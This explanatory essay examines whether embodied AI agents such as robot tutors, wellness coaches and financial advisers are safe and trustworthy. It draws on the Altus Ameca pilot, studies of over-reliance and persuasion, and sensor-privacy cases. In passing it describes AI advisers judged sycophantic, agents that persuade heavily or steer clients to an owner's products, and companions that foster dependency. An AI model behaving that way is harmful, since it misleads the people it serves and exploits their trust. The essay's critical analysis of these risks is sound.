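# Whether embodied AI agents can be safe and trustworthy as teachers, mentors and financial consultants

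## What are these agents, and where are they already used?

An embodied AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that perceives its surroundings and acts through a visible or physical form, such as an animated character on a screen, a pair of glasses with a camera, or a robot. Most current ones run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text by predicting what comes next from patterns in a very large body of writing. Unlike a typed chat program, an agent with many sensors can take in continuous data such as video, sound, gaze, location or touch, and respond with a voice, a gesture or a change of expression. Schools have begun to try these agents as teachers and coaches, and developers could use the same technology to build mentors or financial consultants.

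*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) sorts these systems into three forms. The paper comes from Meta, which sells AI glasses, and it both surveys the field and sets out the company's research plans. Virtual agents are 2D or 3D avatars that talk with people, for instance as guides in an online world. Wearable agents are built into a device the user wears, with cameras and microphones that capture roughly what the wearer sees and hears. The agent gives advice, and the wearer does the physical work. Robotic agents operate a machine in the physical world, using sensors for vision, sound, touch and force.

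The definition excludes software agents that work only through web pages and have no visual form, as well as robots that a person steers from a distance or that follow a fixed script. Many older classroom studies used scripted robots, so they can show how children react to a machine with a face but not what happens when the machine composes its own answers. Studies of chatbots test those answers, but not how people respond when the machine also has a face.

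The three categories are less distinct than their names suggest. Fung and colleagues class androids with artificial skin and motorised faces as virtual agents, because they are built for expression and conversation, but also include Woebot and Wysa, two chatbots for emotional support. With this grouping, a finding about typed chat can easily be mistaken for one about agents with bodies.

### One exchange with a robot tutor

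Fung and colleagues describe an embodied agent as a loop between user, world and agent. Their design centres on a "world model", which predicts what will happen next and plans accordingly. They also want a model of the user's mind, covering what the person knows and intends. A simpler classroom robot can run on a language model and a page of written instructions. In both designs, a question passes through several steps, and each can go wrong.

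Suppose a twelve-year-old asks a robot tutor whether three eighths is more than a half. The microphone picks up the question along with the noise of the room, and software has to detect when the child has finished speaking, often by waiting for a silence of a set length. The robot will interrupt a child who pauses to think if the wait is too short, but too long a wait slows the conversation. The software also uses the camera to locate a face and may estimate its expression, but it can match the voice to the wrong child or mistake concentration for annoyance.

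Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. "Three eighths" may come out as "three eights", and the transcript leaves out any doubt in the pupil's voice. Some newer models process sound directly, which avoids this loss but leaves teachers without a readable record of how the system interpreted the pupil's words.

Before the language model produces an answer, other software gives it the robot's instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes about the pupil stored in the robot's memory or its model of the user. These notes can be out of date or belong to somebody else. If the robot misheard one answer last week, it may have recorded that the pupil is weak at fractions, and that note will affect every later lesson until someone corrects it.

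The language model now composes a reply. A current model will rarely get this sum wrong, but on less familiar problems it can give a false answer as fluently as a true one. A correct reply can also be poor teaching. The model may only state that a half is four eighths, where a good teacher would have asked the pupil to draw both. Fung and colleagues noted in 2025 that language models could solve mathematical problems but had not been designed as tutors, and that guidance that doesn't give away the solution remained underexplored.

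Speech and gesture come last. The agent may speak too fast for a child taking notes, and it can nod confidently while making a mistake. Physical tasks are harder still. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reported a test from November 2026 in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid through household and industrial jobs. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. No model got any laundry into a washing machine, and in a side experiment seven of the nine broke a dish despite being told it was fragile. These results are relevant to a tutor that hands out glassware, but have little bearing on one that only talks.

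Small error rates add up over such a chain. As an illustration, suppose each of six steps (detecting the end of a turn, vision, speech recognition, memory, the language model, speech and gesture) works 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The whole exchange then works 0.98⁶ of the time, or about 89 per cent, and the pupil meets a fault roughly once in nine exchanges. In practice, the steps are not independent. A language model can often correct an earlier error by working out from context that "three eights" meant a fraction, while a wrong note in memory spoils many answers at once.

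This also means that testing the language model alone is not enough to evaluate the robot. In a separate experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra directed physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with a modified version, with no change to the model. Likewise, a robot tutor with a good model can still teach badly if it handles turn-taking poorly.

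### From tool to professional role

A professional role, such as teacher, mentor or financial consultant, is a position in which one person relies on another's knowledge and good faith. A pupil cannot easily check a lesson because they don't yet know the subject. People often have to disclose private matters, such as a debt, a failed exam or a quarrel at home, to get useful help, and they expect the adviser to use that information only for their benefit. By contrast, the user of a tool such as a pocket calculator knows what it is for, can check a result by hand, and tells it nothing private.

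In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a medical example of what the role demands. When an older person misses a dose of medicine, a software agent can send another reminder and a robot can fetch the pills, but neither action establishes whether the person forgot, is confused, has side effects or has decided to refuse. The researchers would like to see agents that focus on a person's changing state rather than on finishing a task, and they name them by combining "companion" and "body". Their paper offers a framework and a research programme. It is useful here because it distinguishes kinds of agent and the ways in which each can fail.

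Ding and colleagues list over-reliance (following the agent's advice when it is wrong) and weaker independent reasoning as risks of learning agents, which explain, tutor and assess. Health agents may handle uncertainty badly and fail to pass a case to a human in time. Companion agents, which build rapport and encourage people to confide, can foster emotional dependency and, in the paper's words, "blur role and relationship boundaries". The proposed remedy for blurred boundaries is to give the agent a defined role and a memory limited to its purpose.

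Boundaries of this kind only work if a change of role is explicit. A human teacher who hears that a pupil has stopped sleeping will usually send the pupil to a counsellor, and seeing a different person makes the change clear. An AI tutor can switch from algebra to sleep in one sentence, with the same face and voice, so the pupil needs to know that the tutor's role has changed, what it may remember in the new role, and which human is responsible for it. The same applies to a budgeting assistant that begins to recommend investments.

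### Safe and trustworthy

An agent is safe if there is good evidence that it is unlikely to cause serious harm in its stated use. The same robot, running the same language model, may be safe as a translator with a teacher beside it and unsafe as a wellness coach alone with a distressed fourteen-year-old. A pilot without reported accidents is not enough on its own to show that an agent is safe, particularly if the pilot was small or nobody looked for harms that develop slowly.

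An agent is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on because it is competent, honest and acts for the person it serves. Users may trust an incompetent agent or distrust a sound one, so a survey of their feelings measures trust but does not show whether the agent is trustworthy. An agent can also be safe without being trustworthy. A tutor that gets dates wrong may cause no serious harm and still not deserve to be relied on. A financial agent can give accurate answers but fail to act for its clients because it steers them to its owner's products.

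### The Altus pilot in San Diego

The fullest public account of a current robot in a professional role is *A Charter School Spent $500,000 on AI-Powered Humanoid Robots* (McWhinney, 2026), written for the news site Voice of San Diego. McWhinney watched a lesson in June at Altus Schools, a San Diego chain of charter schools (publicly funded but independently run). Altus serves pupils who have fallen behind, a disproportionate number of them poor, homeless or disabled. They work mostly on their own and come to resource centres for individual help. The chain paid $500,000 for two Amecas, humanoid robots made by the British firm Engineered Arts. They stand 6 foot 2, have grey silicone faces with moving brows and lips, and use ChatGPT to converse.

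In January, Altus's dean of academic affairs, Cathryn Rambo, announced the robot as part of a research study of "physical AI as a teaching partner" (*Ameca email to families*, 2026). Pupils at one centre would meet it alone and in small groups from the week of January 12, and it would stay until the autumn. It would have four personas: a teacher called Sage, a wellness coach called Remi, a translator called Lexi, and Ari, who would help pupils plan for college and work. Among the kinds of agent that Ding and colleagues distinguish, Sage is a learning agent and Remi is close to a health agent or a companion. Ari is roughly a mentor, and a pupil may not be able to judge its advice for years. Lexi is closest to a tool. Giving the personas separate names is a good design choice because it makes a change of role visible, but all four share one face.

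In the lesson that McWhinney watched, two middle-school pupils interviewed the robot, which was playing the electrical inventor Nikola Tesla. When a girl began her first question, the robot interrupted to ask for her first question. She tried again and got an answer. After that, the children and the robot kept interrupting one another, and each interruption caused another pause. The robot spoke so fast that the pupils asked for its introduction three more times while they wrote it down. Rambo called the lesson "clunky" and pointed out that it was her first attempt.

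These faults are in turn-taking and the pace of speech, at the two ends of the loop. The content the robot produced in between also had a problem. It gave Tesla's dates correctly but credited him with inventing the alternating current system, which oversimplifies the history because other engineers had working alternating-current systems before Tesla patented his. A pupil who first met the subject that morning had no way to notice. Rambo closed by reminding the pupils always to check what the robot tells them, which is sound advice about a tool but is awkward to square with presenting the robot as a teaching partner.

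The Tesla lesson depended on the robot's ability to imitate real people, which Engineered Arts had at first restricted because its engineers saw it as a possible "gateway into inappropriate content". The firm loosened the limits at Altus's request, and an engineer and the school settled by email what historical figures could discuss with children. Some figures stayed off limits, and others became available with certain topics restricted. The robot could speak as Bill Clinton about foreign policy, for example, but was guarded about Monica Lewinsky. As the rapper Tupac Shakur, it described his songs only in vague terms.

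Invented personalities may also have drawbacks for learning. University of Chicago's *To teach social-emotional skills, does a robot need to pretend* describes a study with three groups of pupils: one worked with robots that had fictional feelings and experiences, one with robots that openly said they had none, and one had the ordinary curriculum. Both robot groups learned more of the social and emotional concepts than the third group, and pupils with the factual robots often engaged more deeply with the lesson's vocabulary. The study does not establish whether this carries over to older pupils and open conversation, but if it does, a robot may teach just as well without an invented personality.

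Altus relies mainly on its staff for safety. Despite the earlier promise of one-on-one instruction, children are never alone with the robots, according to Rambo. She also told Voice of San Diego that the machine records no data and that its memory is wiped after every interaction. Wiping the memory protects pupils' privacy, but it also removes a step of the loop, because the robot has no record of a pupil's earlier mistakes. Having staff present makes serious harm less likely, but it also means that a good result would be weak evidence of how the same robot would perform unsupervised.

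Wayne Holmes, who studies AI in education at University College London, found the wellness coach the most disturbing part, and called machine support for mental health "frightening beyond all words". Altus plans something much milder, such as tips for a pupil nervous about exams, and Rambo said that staff would never put a pupil upset by a family argument in front of the robot. But staff cannot control what a pupil brings up with it, so the adult in the room has to notice when exam nerves turn out to be something worse.

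Holmes also objected that no independent evidence at scale shows such tools to be effective or safe. Neil Selwyn of Monash University, who has studied classroom technology for decades, argued that AI gives teachers more work because someone has to fix its glitches and correct its misstatements. He dismissed the humanoid body as "a show, a charade, a spectacle". Sherry Turkle of MIT would have spent the money on tutors, mentors or healthy snacks. None of the three reported measurements from the pilot. Altus officials hoped for statistically meaningful gains in test scores, but in June they had no hard data on performance and no end date for the pilot. The pupils' most common word for the robot was "creepy", though some stopped calling it that after a session.

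No results from autumn 2026 appear to be public. Any higher scores will be hard to interpret without a comparison group, and there is none in McWhinney's account. Pupils who work with Ameca also get close attention from a teacher and the novelty of a half-million-dollar robot, and either could raise scores for a while.

### Other robots, and advice without a body

Elsewhere, the machines are mostly limited to visits and small trials. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs keeps two donated humanoids, both named Ami, in its library and takes them to classes. According to KOAA's *UCCS adds humanoid AI, 'Ami', robots to campus as learning tools*, students write the robot's role in ordinary language, and one class made it a coach that evaluates business ideas. The first rule in those instructions is to always answer when asked. That rule suits a demonstration but would be a defect in a professional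 role, because a competent adviser sometimes has to admit ignorance or refer the person to someone else.

A private school in Hialeah, Florida, spent $30,000 on a robot called Captain Pepper. The Miami Herald noted that the school does not have to follow the public district's curriculum or guidance. The English Language Institute at UC San Diego introduced international medical students and professionals to a humanoid named RIA. Fortune (2026) reported that Salamanca, in upstate New York, planned a school robot.

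Two school demonstrations took opposite approaches to reading children's facial expressions. In September 2026, a ChatGPT-equipped robot called Miroki, whose camera can recognise facial expressions, joined a single lesson on living with AI at a high school in Mishima, Japan, according to News On Japan's *Humanoid Robot Brings AI Into the Classroom*. The electronics company Honor brought two humanoids to a primary school in Monza, Italy, a visit that Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi HONOR in una scuola primaria di Monza* dates to 26 November. In future, one of them would walk between the desks and point out mistakes in pupils' work, and Honor would switch off its expression recognition around children. La Tecnica della Scuola's *I robot umanoidi entrano in una scuola primaria* adds that neither robot yet had the European certification it would need.

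Far more machine advice today comes from agents without a body than from embodied ones. Chidi, a learning assistant that runs on Anthropic's Claude model, is open to more than 200,000 students of the African training company ALX. According to the partners' own figures in iAfrica's *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*, about 22,900 students used it in its first year and held nearly 68,000 conversations. That is about one eligible student in nine, with an average of about three conversations each. The partners have published no data on learning, so these figures don't show whether students benefited.

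Alpha Schools, a US chain of AI-based schools, is expanding to 50 campuses (Axios, *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses*, 2026). Gerald LeTendre, an education professor at Penn State, told Axios that AI tutoring can help but that AI-based school models risk confusing tutoring with teaching. This confusion also matters for safety, because a school that has tested software on practice exercises may assume it is fit for the rest of a teacher's job.

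Embodied financial consultants appear to be rare. None of the robots in these trials advises anyone on savings, debt or investments. The closest is the business-idea coach in Colorado Springs, but the students there were learning to write instructions and had no money at stake. Almost all the evidence on machine financial advice therefore comes from software on a screen, and any effect of a face or voice on clients' decisions has to be inferred from other roles.

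## Does a body make people trust an AI more than it deserves?

Designers of embodied agents often count trust among the benefits of a body. Fung and colleagues list greater user trust as one purpose of embodiment. *Botson* (2026), which introduces a low-cost robot run by a language model, attributes the underuse of AI to a "trust deficit" and proposes a physical form as a solution. But more trust helps users only if they currently trust the agent less than it deserves. If a language model gives the same advice through a text box and through a robot, the advice is equally good, so any extra trust in the robot is a response to its form.

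### Measuring misplaced trust

Researchers can use a survey to measure how much people trust an agent, but to find out whether people trust it too much, they have to check how often people follow its correct and wrong advice. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct advice that they reject.

Suppose an agent gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 of them right, to people who cannot tell good advice from bad. Suppose also that they follow 70 per cent of the advice when they read it on a screen and 85 per cent when a robot delivers it.

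| | Screen | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 56 | 68 |
| Right advice rejected | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong advice followed | 14 | 17 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 | 3 |

With the robot, under-reliance falls from 30 to 15 per cent and over-reliance rises from 70 to 85 per cent. People follow 12 more pieces of correct advice and three more pieces of wrong advice, so they benefit overall only if a wrong piece does less than four times as much harm as a correct piece does good. A pupil learning vocabulary probably benefits, because a later lesson can correct a mistaken word. But if each correct financial tip saves £100 and each wrong one loses £1,000, the robot's clients gain £1,200 from the extra correct advice and lose £3,000 from the extra wrong advice, leaving them £1,800 worse off than people who used the screen.

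Real users are only slightly better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI without a body gave advice that was right on 75 per cent of trials. People rejected 30.5 per cent of all the advice, and about two thirds of what they rejected was right. Those figures imply that people followed about 61 per cent of the wrong advice (over-reliance) and rejected about 28 per cent of the right advice (under-reliance). When the advice was more detailed and came with explanations, people were right to follow or reject it on 66.9 per cent of trials, up from 61.8 per cent. They improved because they followed the AI more often, and they got no better at spotting its mistakes. Somebody who followed all the advice would have scored 75 per cent, so a single score for "appropriate reliance" can favour blindly following an agent that is usually right.

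Other common measures have a similar weakness. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the "switch fraction", or how often people switch from their own first answer to the AI's, and the "weight of advice", or how far they move towards it. If I guess that a repair will cost £1,000, an agent estimates £2,000 and I settle on £1,600, the weight is 0.6. Researchers can't identify over-reliance from either number unless they also know which advice was wrong. One way to know is to plant the errors, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) did. It measured how much of the planted misinformation ended up in people's finished work. Some of the people who relied on the model most doubted an answer and asked follow-up questions, but adopted it anyway.

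Self-reported trust is a poor substitute for these measures. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people reported more trust in an agent that looked more human, but their willingness to follow its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. In *[AI peers] are people learning from the same standpoint* (Joo and Ko, 2025), 56 Korean high-school pupils rated their trust in AI-generated video characters, a mentor and two teammates, at 3.51 out of 4. The characters followed a script and the study didn't test the pupils with wrong advice, so the score is little evidence of whether they would have noticed any.

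### Early experiments with robots

The best-known evidence of misplaced trust in robots predates current language models. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it made obvious navigation errors. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit. All 26 participants followed it, although they could have left through the door they had entered through. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave by the way they had entered.

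This is strong evidence that people may follow a machine after seeing it fail. It is weaker evidence that a body increases trust, because the experiment did not compare the robot with a loudspeaker or an illuminated sign giving the same directions. People in smoke may follow any confident instruction, and some participants probably assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, so it was not an AI agent in the sense that Fung and colleagues use.

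*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested whether robots can exert social pressure. It adapted a classic psychology experiment in which a person judges which of several lines matches another in length, after hearing others give a plainly wrong answer. In this version, the others were three small humanoid robots. The 43 children, aged seven to nine, got 87 per cent of the answers right when alone and 75 per cent with the robots present. Of their wrong answers with the robots present, 74 per cent matched the robots'. The 60 adults went along with a group of humans, but not with the robots.

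The difference in age matters for schools. A child may repeat a robot's wrong answer even when the right one is visible, and a pupil learning a new subject can't check the answer by looking, as the children in the experiment could with the lines on a card. However, those children faced three robots that agreed with one another, which puts more pressure on a child than a single tutor would.

People can still lose trust in an agent that has a body. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes research in which older adults liked a robot that behaved warmly, but trusted it much less after it made a medication error. The older adults had more time to think than people in a smoky corridor, and a clearer idea of what the error meant.

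### The same model with and without a body

Experiments with current models can isolate the effect of a body by changing the AI's form while keeping the language model the same. In *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 92 people each talked to an AI for about seven minutes. Most talked to a version of themselves 30 years older, which appeared as text, a voice, or a lifelike avatar with their own aged face. A control group talked to a neutral voice agent. Ratings of trust and persuasiveness did not differ significantly between the groups, but the groups averaged fewer than 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

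Two other studies do not support the idea that a human figure automatically wins trust. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), people rated their trust in a voice-only agent at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.05 for a virtual human, a small gap relative to the spread of the ratings. *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025) asked 165 people to imagine themselves as hip-surgery patients using a medical avatar. Of the screen elements they rated, the written answer at the bottom added more to their trust than the hospital's logo or the use of its brochures. They rated the avatar low for human-like appearance.

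A physical robot had clearer effects over a longer period. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025), 26 university students did daily cognitive behavioural therapy exercises at home for two weeks. This therapy teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. GPT-3.5 guided the exercises through a small crocheted robot for 14 students and a chatbot for the other 12. The share of replies containing intimate opinions or feelings rose from 27 to 42 per cent with the robot and fell from 20 to 12 per cent with the chatbot. Active engagement also rose with the robot and fell with the chatbot. The groups were small, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone followed bad advice.

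Reviews of the wider research also report mixed results. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites one study that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, and another that found none between a robot and a smart speaker. In the second study, however, people were more willing to continue with the robot after the system failed. That tolerance could help a pupil keep working through a technical fault, but it could also keep a client with an adviser they should have dismissed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found that people trusted text more than embodied or voice agents in healthcare, but based this on only two papers from one research group. Another study linked a physical body to higher trust in casual settings.

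None of these experiments compared how often people followed the same planted errors when one model was presented as a robot, an avatar and plain text. Such a test is feasible. If each person received one piece of wrong advice, detecting a rise in over-reliance from 70 to 85 per cent would take roughly 120 people per group by the usual statistical standards. Until someone runs this test, the claim that bodies cause over-reliance on modern agents is plausible but unproven.

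### When a human likeness lowers trust

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more human-like, until the likeness is close but imperfect and the robots suddenly seem eerie. He called this drop in affinity the uncanny valley. It may explain why some Altus pupils found Ameca creepy.

Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust, 41 of which tested a link between them. Of these, 17 reported that eeriness affected trust directly, 24 found an indirect effect or one that depended on circumstances, and 10 found none. Some studies fall into two of these groups. In one of the strongest studies, Mathur and Reichling (2016) showed people pictures of robot faces and asked how much of a virtual $100 they would entrust to each. People entrusted less to the faces in the uncanny valley.

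The effect also depends on the agent's role and the user. In a study of 505 people by Jung and colleagues, an almost human robot lost less trust when the researchers presented it as a tutor than as a hotel clerk. Tu and colleagues surveyed 255 people and found that young and middle-aged adults' trust dipped when agents looked almost human, while the trust of those aged 60 to 87 kept rising with human likeness. If that result holds for live agents, older people are the least likely to feel the discomfort that can protect users from trusting an agent with a very human face too much.

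Most of this evidence comes from pictures and videos. In 42 of the 53 studies, nobody interacted with an agent in real time, and no study measured trust by how people behaved in a live encounter. Some Altus pupils stopped calling Ameca creepy after one session, so first impressions may wear off. Eeriness is also a bad safeguard because it makes people warier of good advice as well as bad.

### Strong influence without a body

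Language models can be very persuasive in plain text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human or AI. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more.

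In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with the unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. It sent about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, though the debaters had also had extra coaching by then. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

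A robot speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute would need about two minutes to say what the AI sent in one message, so speech could weaken the method that worked so well in text. A face might make up for this by building rapport, but the experiments did not test that. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which video persuaded people only slightly better than text.

People can change their minds for good reasons, so being persuaded by an AI doesn't necessarily mean relying on it too much. The AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points after five to ten months among people who answered again, and a follow-up after about four and a half months found no effect on new donations. But a tutor or adviser talks to the same person many times, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

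A model's instructions probably matter too. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. Participants judged the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human, but also more sycophantic, and donations did not differ between the three groups. Hackenburg's model had explicit instructions to raise money. An adviser's instructions may therefore affect a client's decisions more than the design of its face does.

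### Attention and social reflexes

There is a good case for giving some agents a body, because a robot in the room can hold a learner's attention. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* reports two experiments in which people kept to an online therapy programme better with a robot than with an on-screen avatar or, in one experiment, a text-only site. Some tutoring research also favours physical robots. *Exploring child engagement in a multi-robot tutor-peer learning scenario* describes a study in which learners recalled more vocabulary with a physical tutor than with an avatar or a voice. A machine that speaks and gestures could also help young children, people with poor sight, and adults who struggle to read.

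The case against embodied AI starts from the finding that people apply social rules to machines. They may take turns, return a favour or avoid giving offence even when they know the machine isn't a person. *Responsible Personalisation* argues that the same adaptive behaviour can be more persuasive and authoritative in a robot than in software without a body. In *If I Can See You* (2026), several people interviewed about close relationships with AI expected to tell a human-like figure more than they would tell a voice on a phone. A designer can use these social responses to keep a shy pupil talking, or to make a customer feel rude for refusing an offer. An AI with a pleasant persona can win trust even while giving worse advice, and a constant companion can encourage emotional dependence.

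These arguments are compatible, because a body can increase both attention to the task and deference to the agent. The extra attention is worth the risk only if it brings a benefit that people couldn't get in a less risky way. In the two therapy experiments, better adherence did not significantly improve loneliness or mood. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2024) compared a robot, a chatbot using the same model, and paper worksheets among 38 students. Distress fell significantly with the robot and the worksheets, but not with the chatbot. The robot may therefore have made up for a weakness of chat without being more effective than paper.

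Someone who can't read a screen needs speech, but speech doesn't require a face, so accessibility is only a limited reason to give an agent a body. A physical body is easier to justify where the agent has to point at an object or demonstrate a movement, or where a trial has shown that learners do better with it. Few of those conditions apply to a financial consultant.

### Which remedies work?

A useful remedy reduces over-reliance without making people reject more good advice. Most results on such remedies come from software on a screen, so it is uncertain how well the remedies would work in a robot.

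Telling people how confident the AI is has had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence made people more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow incorrect ones. Questions that prompted users to think also helped, while written explanations had no significant effect. But in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), an experiment with 400 people tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that only implied their conclusion. Each reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't improve people's judgement of when to rely on the model. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

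According to the same paper, another large experiment found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while cited sources reduced over-reliance. Listeners can't easily check a source that a robot names aloud, so an adviser that speaks should also show its answer and sources on a screen.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports some of the largest measured reductions in over-reliance and under-reliance. Its language-model assistant gave low-trust users a reason for its answer and high-trust users a reason for a different answer. Over-reliance among high-trust users fell from 56.4 to 42.4 per cent, so they still followed more than two fifths of the wrong advice. Under-reliance among low-trust users fell from 65.1 to 44.4 per cent. The method also requires the system to know how much each person trusts it, and a seller could instead use that knowledge to reassure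 customers who had begun to doubt.

People are entitled to know that an agent is a machine, and making this obvious prevents deception, but it is unlikely to reduce over-reliance much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and the people who followed Robinette's robot through the smoke could see that it was a robot.

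A tutor may lose little from a less human design, judging by the University of Chicago robots, but there is no good test of whether such a design affects over-reliance. In Kulms and Kopp's experiment, human likeness changed how much trust people reported but not how far they followed the advice. A less human design might therefore reduce the excess trust people report without changing their behaviour.

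Limiting how much an agent says at once may do more to reduce its influence. In Hackenburg's second experiment, restricting the AI to messages of human length and speed cut its effect on opinions by about 4 points. It also cut participants' ratings of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points out of 100. A tutor has to weigh that loss, but an adviser recommending a risky investment has little reason to hurry.

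## What do the sensors reveal about people, and who gets the data?

People may tell a robot more than they would type, as the students with the crocheted therapy robot did. An embodied agent's sensors also pick up things nobody chose to disclose, such as the state of a living room or an argument next door. Fung and colleagues note that smart glasses can go anywhere with the wearer, and that a home robot has access to a household's private spaces and routines.

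### What each sensor takes in

| Sensor | What it records | What someone could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Faces, posture, rooms, papers and screens in view | Identity, mood, disability, household income |
| Microphone | Words, tone of voice, background noise | Identity, illness, a family quarrel |
| Gaze tracker | Where the eyes rest and for how long | Reading ability, interest, attraction |
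| Location | Places and times | Home address, religion, medical visits |
| Touch and movement | Pressure, grip, motion of head and hands | Identity, a tremor, tiredness |

Researchers have measured how well some kinds of sensor data identify people. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to single out 95 per cent of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone-location records. Nair and colleagues (2023) used 100 seconds of head and hand movements to identify individual players among more than 55,000 users of a virtual-reality game, with 94 per cent accuracy. Removing names from such records is therefore weak protection, because someone who knows a little about a person's movements can find the rest of that person's record.

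Face recognition is less consistent across groups of people. Louise DeCandia, the privacy chief of New York's education department, said in WAMC's *New York state bans facial recognition technology in schools* that false matches are a particular problem for people of colour, older women, children and transgender students. Guesses about a household's income from its furniture, or about a quarrel from raised voices, are harder to test because a researcher would need to know each household's actual income and whether its members had quarrelled.

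Inferring emotion from faces is the most disputed inference. Software can detect that the corners of a mouth have risen, but that doesn't establish that the person is happy. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, concluded that people express the same emotion differently depending on culture and situation, and that one facial movement can accompany several emotions. For example, a pupil may scowl because of anger, concentration or glare from a window.

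Facial expressions match emotions more often than chance, and an AI tutor could combine them with the pupil's voice and answers. But even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms when the condition is rare. If 30 pupils in a school of 1,000 are seriously distressed, and the software flags 80 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others, it flags 24 pupils who are seriously distressed and 97 who are not. About four in five flags are therefore wrong.

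Ordinary conversation may reveal more than any of these signals. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a profile of one user, a 52-year-old customer service worker, built by the service behind a pocket-sized companion robot. The profile recorded that she felt isolated and had trouble trusting her family. The service drew such profiles from what people said, without needing to read their faces. This one would be useful to a swindler or to a financial adviser who earned commission.

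### From the robot to the subcontractors

The same robot, the Eiliko, made by the Chinese company Energize Lab, shows where recordings can go. Sammy Azdoufal, an independent security researcher, bought one in 2026 and examined its app and servers. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports that the robot's language model runs remotely, so the device sends its owner's speech over the internet to Energize Lab's servers in Beijing. Azdoufal found that the app used unencrypted addresses to reach those servers, which means anyone able to intercept the traffic can read it.

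On the servers, software turns the speech into text. A robot maker's staff could then read the conversation, and the company could keep it or train its models on it unless a law or contract prevented this. Energize Lab stored conversations as readable text, and its system analysed them every night to fill in household profiles with 24 categories of information, including names, ages, addresses and family relationships.

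The text then goes to Qwen, a language model owned by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A model supplier has to receive the words to answer them, but its contract with the robot maker determines how long it may keep them and whether it may train on them. The family will probably never see that contract. Energize Lab promised in its privacy policy to delete audio once partners such as Alibaba Cloud had processed it. Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* reports that short clips still remained at public web addresses.

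Organisations that don't handle any conversations can still create a risk. Energize Lab shared a server with two organisations in Pakistan, one of them a college, and in March 2026 attackers installed malicious software through the college's website. Azdoufal believed this had brought the attackers close to being able to replace the robots' software, though he found no evidence that they had done so.

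Suppliers may also take data directly from the user's phone. Apitor, another Chinese company, sells robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, Android users had to turn on location sharing before they could use the toys. A ready-made software component in the app then sent the children's precise location to the component's developer, who could use it for any purpose, including advertising. Apitor did not tell parents or get their consent.

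The law firm Perkins Coie's note on the case, *Minor Coordinates, Major Concerns*, dates the complaint to 2 September 2025. A federal court later entered the settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co*. Apitor must delete the data or obtain parents' consent, and is responsible for any outside software it uses. It has to pay the $500,000 penalty only if it lied about being unable to afford it.

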